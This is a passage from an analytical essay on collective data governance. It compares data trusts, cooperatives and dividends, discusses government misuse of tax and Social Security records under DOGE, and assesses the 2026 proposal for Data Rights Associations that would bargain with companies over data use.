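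In a private data trust, people pool their data, or their rights over it, under independent trustees. The trustees negotiate with users of the data and have a fiduciary duty to put the contributors' interests first. This could suit people who have no time for meetings and votes. Viljoen mainly objects that these trusts generally represent only the people who supply data and ignore the people it will be used on.

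The fiduciary duty could even make things worse for Ben. Suppose Adam and other tattoo enthusiasts form a trust, and TattooView AI makes a generous offer for their pictures. Unless the trust's terms say otherwise, a trustee who turned it down for Ben's sake might breach his duty to Adam. A cooperative has more freedom, because its members can vote to earn less. But they have no obligation to, and Ben has no vote.

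A cooperative could partly fix this with rules that ban sales to the police, reserve board seats for groups its data might harm, or require an independent review before each new use. Open membership would help less, because Ben would have to know in advance that someone would use the tattoo pictures against people like him, and he would then have one vote among many contributors with different interests.

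The harder problem is that a cooperative's rules bind only its own data, so TattooView AI could buy similar pictures from people who never joined, or from a rival cooperative with looser rules. A cooperative that refused to sell would be in Cate's position with Waterorg, because a company could still learn about the cooperative's members from similar people outside it. To protect Ben, a cooperative would need to include nearly everyone with useful pictures, or a law would have to impose the same limits on all buyers. If the law also made membership compulsory, the cooperative would be close to a public body and would need the kind of democratic legitimacy that Viljoen asks of Waterorg.

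European law shows that it is hard to combine collective bargaining with individual rights. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, recognises data cooperatives as a kind of data intermediary. Intermediaries must register with a national authority and may not use the data for their own ends. When the law was a draft, Viljoen noted that many commentators thought it would violate fundamental rights by letting people hand over rights that are supposed to be inalienable. Under the final text, people cannot waive their GDPR rights. A cooperative can therefore negotiate for Cate and Dan, but it cannot stop Dan from consenting to a separate deal. This limit protects Dan from his own cooperative, but it also weakens the pair's agreement to refuse.

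Few organisations have registered. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Registration would become voluntary, and an intermediary would no longer have to keep its service in a legally separate company, only functionally separate from its other business. This might attract more providers, including large companies with other products to sell. The changes would not address Viljoen's objection, since neither the current nor the proposed rules require an intermediary to represent the people its clients draw inferences about.

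The four arrangements compare as follows. The entries for public data trusts describe what Viljoen's standard would require, and an actual trust might not meet that standard.

| Arrangement | Who decides? | Who is represented? | Can one leave? | Who gets the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data trust | A public or independent body under law | Everyone affected, including people who supplied no data | Not always, since collection may be compulsory | The public, mainly through services |
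| Data cooperative | Members, usually by vote | Members | Yes, but others' data may still reveal much about them | Members, or projects they choose |
| Private data trust | Trustees, within the trust's terms | People who pooled their data or rights | Depends on the terms | Contributors, or purposes set by the terms |
| Data dividend | Companies decide on data use; individuals or legislators settle the payment | Nobody, unless a public fund also gets a say in company decisions | People can refuse to sell, but cannot leave a tax-funded scheme's data collection by refusing the money | Individuals |

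## State abuse of data and the 2026 plan for bargaining associations

Of the four arrangements, only a public data trust would have to represent Ben, but it could also give his data to the government. Unlike TattooView AI, a government can arrest and jail people, deport them, stop their benefits or remove them from the electoral roll, and it can do so using records it collected for a harmless purpose. Suppose Waterorg's residents vote fairly to share their household records during a drought. The same records suggest how many people live in each home, and a later government might search them for undocumented immigrants. Because collection was compulsory, Cate could not have stayed out of the database, and the immigrants most at risk could not vote against the government that misused it. A fair vote when the data is collected may therefore protect people very little, since the data can outlast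 the majority that approved its collection.

### DOGE and the tax records

Viljoen describes this danger herself in *The Right Understands That All Governance Is Data Governance* (2025), an essay about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team associated with Elon Musk that took over much of the federal bureaucracy early in President Trump's second term. She thinks DOGE's real aim was to centralise the government's data, rather than to save money, so that a few people with software could do the work of many officials. That would remove practical obstacles that had protected people. For example, US immigration law already gives the president great power, and courts rarely interfere, so the main limit on mass deportation was the difficulty of finding people.

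Her examples include an agreement to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). That example is awkward for her 2021 article, which used the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to show that compulsory collection can be legitimate. The administration also put immigrants' names on the Social Security Administration's file of dead people, which could cut them off from banks, credit cards and state benefits. Viljoen adds that such abuse makes future collection harder, because people stop giving information to agencies they no longer trust. If undocumented workers stop filing tax returns, the IRS loses revenue as well as data.

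Courts have since stopped some of this. The IRS began processing ICE's requests for up to 1.28 million addresses in July 2025 and had shared 47,289 records before a judge blocked the policy, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the block in September 2026. ICE had needed only to enter a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. But the same court had ruled in February that tax law probably allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a complete request, as the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. ICE could presumably try again with complete requests, and the injunction does little for people whose addresses it has already received.

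In April 2026 another appeals court threw out limits on DOGE's access to Social Security records because the challengers had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026)). By then the government had admitted that DOGE staff had mishandled records. One staff member had signed a voter-data agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states.

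Judge Julius Richardson, in an opinion that five colleagues joined, would have gone further. He thought the challengers probably had no right to sue, because general access to a vast database is unlike targeted snooping on one person. His reasoning would leave a gap similar to the one Viljoen finds in data law for people like Ben.

A third dispute concerns SAVE, a system that states have long used to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. The administration added Social Security and other records so that states could also check their voter rolls. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the result an unlawful centralised database and set it aside in June. The Supreme Court let the expanded system operate again on 25 September, shortly before the midterm elections.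 In Texas, SAVE had identified 2,724 registered voters as possible noncitizens, and county officials later confirmed that at least 578 (21 per cent) were citizens. *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges* (Knutson, 2026) reports these figures for Democracy Docket, which openly opposes the policy, but they come from the state's own announcements.

### Why Viljoen still wants public data

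The administration was also destroying public data. Viljoen lists cuts to climate records and to statistics on drug use, mental health and maternal deaths. The administration had dismantled expert panels too, in her view so that it could manipulate economic data. A government that wants to avoid scrutiny gains from both policies, because it learns more about individuals while the public learns less about its record. If the left responded only by keeping data from the state, that would not restore the lost statistics, and private companies might start selling replacements.

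The left has mostly fought DOGE in court, which she calls the right posture for now, but she doubts that its wariness of public power has achieved much beyond "yet another rule over which to cry foul". This seems to underrate the tax-privacy law that Congress passed after the Watergate scandal, which sets detailed conditions for releasing records. Judges used those conditions to stop the transfers to ICE.

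Her argument about lost statistics is stronger, but it mainly supports collecting data about populations. Maternal deaths can be counted without giving immigration officers anyone's address. Waterorg is a harder case, since it might need household records. The essay calls on left-wing researchers to decide which systems they want to build, but does not explain how to stop a hostile government from taking those systems over.

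### Huq's public trust

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tries to answer that question by separating ownership from custody. In *The Public Trust in Data* (2021), he borrows the public trust doctrine, which American courts have applied to rivers, beaches and oyster beds. Under this doctrine, the state manages a resource for the public and may not let a few powerful interests take it. Huq would start with location data. Companies would keep it on their own servers, but the public would become its beneficial owner, and a city or state would decide what companies could do with it. The trust could charge companies a fee and spend the money on residents. It could also forbid them to train facial recognition on photographs, or require them to make location data available for tracking disease. If officials abused the trust, an attorney general or a private party could sue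 them.

This would help Ben if the trust also banned training on tattoo pictures. It would also make the data harder for a new government to get, because officials would not have the database in their own building. But most of the abuses in Viljoen's essay involve records that the government already holds, and the IRS cannot leave tax returns with a private company. Private custody is also weak protection by itself, as Venntel's sale of phone locations to immigration authorities showed. Huq's trust could ban such sales, though a city probably could not keep the data from a federal agency with a valid warrant.

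Public purposes can lead governments to hold data themselves, as one of Huq's own examples shows. Since 2019 New York City has required Uber and Lyft to give it the time, place and route of each trip. Huq counts this as a step towards a public trust, but it gives city officials the kind of custody his design is meant to avoid. His model also depends on judges acting in time, which they did not do in the tax case.

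### The plan for bargaining associations

In August 2026 Viljoen and three co-authors published *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), a plan that relies less on the state. Under the plan, Congress and the states would create Data Rights Associations (DRAs), certified membership bodies that would bargain with companies over the collection and use of data. Viljoen's co-authors are Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which published the brief; Matt Prewitt, a co-founder of the RadicalxChange Foundation; and Lacey Strahm of OpenMined. According to an endnote, not every author necessarily endorses every argument.

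The plan is modelled on American labour law. A right of digital association would let people, households, churches, small businesses and similar groups form or join associations. A right to collective informational bargaining would require companies to negotiate with an association that had enough members, and would send deadlocks to neutral arbitrators. A right to fair representation would require an association's officers to act with care and loyalty towards members, who could sue if the officers did not.

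Facebook's experiment with user votes helps explain why Cochrane and colleagues want associations. In 2009 the company began letting users comment and vote on changes to its data policies, but few took part, and it ended the scheme in 2012. Cochrane and colleagues blame the design, because users knew much less than the company and could only accept or reject options that Facebook had written. An association could hire experts and write its own proposals.

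For example, suppose Anna and other users of Pineapple, her pregnancy app, set up an association to stop the app from selling pregnancy predictions to employment agencies. They would organise as a non-profit and apply to a regulator, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state consumer agency. They would have to show that the association was solvent, controlled by its members and technically competent, though it could hire outside help.

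The association would then need a certificate to bargain with Pineapple. One suggested threshold is 25,000 members with accounts, and another is a membership that brings the company an estimated $1 million a year. A smaller group could join a coalition, or show that the app was causing significant and sustained harm to a community that broadly represents others. Once certified, the association would notify Pineapple of the users it represented, its timetable and the information it needed.

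Pineapple would have to meet the association at reasonable times and provide relevant information, such as which agencies bought its predictions. It could not give members a worse service, pay them to leave or offer them separate terms without the association's permission. If the association demanded an end to sales to employment agencies, but Pineapple would only let each user opt out, each side would submit a final offer and the arbitrators would choose one. This should discourage extreme demands. If the association also asked for half of Pineapple's revenue, the arbitrators might prefer the company's offer, and the association would lose the protection it cared about most. The authors do not say what standard the arbitrators should use.

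If the association won, the term would bind Pineapple and cover every member. The company would also have to publish quarterly reports on what data it collected and how it used it, and submit to independent checks. The association would have to renew its certificate periodically by showing that it still met the threshold.

The authors are optimistic that compliance can be checked. With cryptographic attestation, a company's servers can prove which software they are running, as Apple's already do for some AI requests. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without sharing their data with each other. Employers around Boston use it to measure wage gaps among about one in six of the area's workers without revealing individual salaries. These methods could show that Pineapple's approved system obeyed the rules, but they would be less useful if the company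 had copied the data to an unchecked system.

Funding could be a bigger problem. An association could charge members, take a share of the payments it won for them, accept donations or collect fees from companies at rates fixed by law. An association that just met both thresholds would have 25,000 members who brought Pineapple $1 million a year, or $40 each. If it won them 10 per cent of that revenue, they would get $100,000, or $4 each, before the association took anything for lawyers and auditors. Small associations would probably need donors or partners.

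### People who never join

The plan would do more for non-members than most data cooperatives or private data trusts do. If a term protected a widely shared interest and could reasonably apply to everyone in a similar position, Pineapple would have to offer it to users outside the association and make it their default. A ban on selling users' data to employment agencies would probably qualify, but payments to authors for the use of their books would go only to members.

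Users could still opt out of the default, so the problem of people revealing things about one another would remain. If Pineapple had a million users and only 5 per cent opted out, it would have data from 50,000 people. That might be enough to predict whether Becca was pregnant.

Becca would have some standing of her own. Cochrane and colleagues distinguish the point of collection, where a company captures data, from the point of use, where it turns data into a product. They define data subjects to include people whom a product foreseeably affects, even if none of the data came from them. Becca and Ben could therefore join or form associations. Including people like them fits Viljoen's 2021 argument closely and is the plan's clearest advantage over bodies that represent only contributors.

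It would still be hard for them to use. They would first have to learn that the product existed and find others it affected. The account-based thresholds would exclude Becca. To meet the harm-based one, her association would have to show significant and sustained harm, and by then the agencies might have rejected many applicants. Ben's association could bargain with TattooView AI, but the plan is about commercial uses of data and would not obviously give the association a right to bargain with the police.

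The associations could be more inclusive than an elected body in one respect. The proposed definition of an individual data subject doesn't require citizenship, so undocumented immigrants could join. An association could demand that apps stop selling location data to immigration authorities, which would close the route that Venntel provided. But immigrants might hesitate to put their names on a membership list after what happened to the tax records. The authors suggest credentials that would let people prove they are real without revealing their identities.

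The government could abuse its power to certify associations. Associations would have to serve the public interest, judged by factors like those regulators use for broadcasting licences, and could lose their right to operate. The Supreme Court has allowed Trump to fire an FTC commissioner whose policy views differed from his, as States United reported. A president with that power might press the FTC to reject an immigrants' association. Certification by the states would reduce the risk, at least in states willing to resist.

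### Rival associations

Associations with different aims might undercut one another. One might sell its members' chatbot conversations for AI training, while another tried to keep such data out of AI companions. The plan includes several protections. A person could generally be under only one association's terms for a given product, associations could sue one another for bad faith or collusion, and a company could not offer one of them a secret deal.

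If many associations wanted to bargain with the same company, a regulator could combine them. Suppose there were three large, three medium-sized and three small associations. Any five of the nine could approve a final offer, but two of the three small ones could block it. The group would then approve several final offers by plurality. This would protect minorities, but the company could end up with different terms for different people, and could still use data from the most permissive association to learn about everyone else.

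The plan has two rules that might apply. One would let an association seek damages or a court order if another's deal unreasonably impaired its members' rights. Ben's association might use it against tattoo enthusiasts who licensed their pictures to TattooView AI. The other would generally forbid an association to interfere with a company's arrangements with outsiders, unless those arrangements misused data its own members had helped to produce. Ben did not help to produce Adam's photograph in any ordinary sense. If sharing a tattoo counted as co-production, people could challenge almost any deal over data. Otherwise, Ben would have to rely on the rule about unreasonable harm, and a court would have to decide how broadly it applied.

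Low participation could also weaken the associations, as it weakened Facebook's votes. To help people join, companies would show them a randomly ordered list of associations, and software might match them with one. An association could therefore pass 25,000 members even if few of them ever voted. Regulators could check whether members were engaged, and dissatisfied members could leave, but inattentive members would supervise their officers poorly.

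### Compared with the 2021 article

The brief, like the 2021 article, treats data as jointly produced and rejects individual consent as a safeguard. They differ on what collective bodies should protect. In 2021, Viljoen was mainly concerned with inequality and domination between groups. The brief focuses more on the health of families, churches, schools and other communities, and on AI products that its authors think damage them.

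The 2026 plan also questions whether any regulator could judge all uses of data in advance, and whether one set of rules would suit communities with different values. It still calls for minimum legal protections and needs a regulator to certify associations and oversee bargaining. But it would let voluntary groups make many decisions that Viljoen's earlier article gave to public institutions.

They also want people to be paid in proportion to the data they contribute, which is hard to reconcile with Viljoen's criticism of data dividends. Collective bargaining could raise the low price of data, but Becca would still get nothing. This does not show that Viljoen has changed her mind. She does not describe the plan as a reversal, and it is unclear from the endnote which of the plan's arguments she accepts.

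The plan would not give Waterorg the power to collect records from everyone. The authors suggest that legislators could exempt research and non-commercial uses, which might keep a public water authority outside the bargaining system. Without an exemption, Cate and her neighbours might form an association and restrict data that the driest districts needed. Even with an exemption, Waterorg would need a separate law to compel collection, and that law would need safeguards to stop a future government from using the records for something else.
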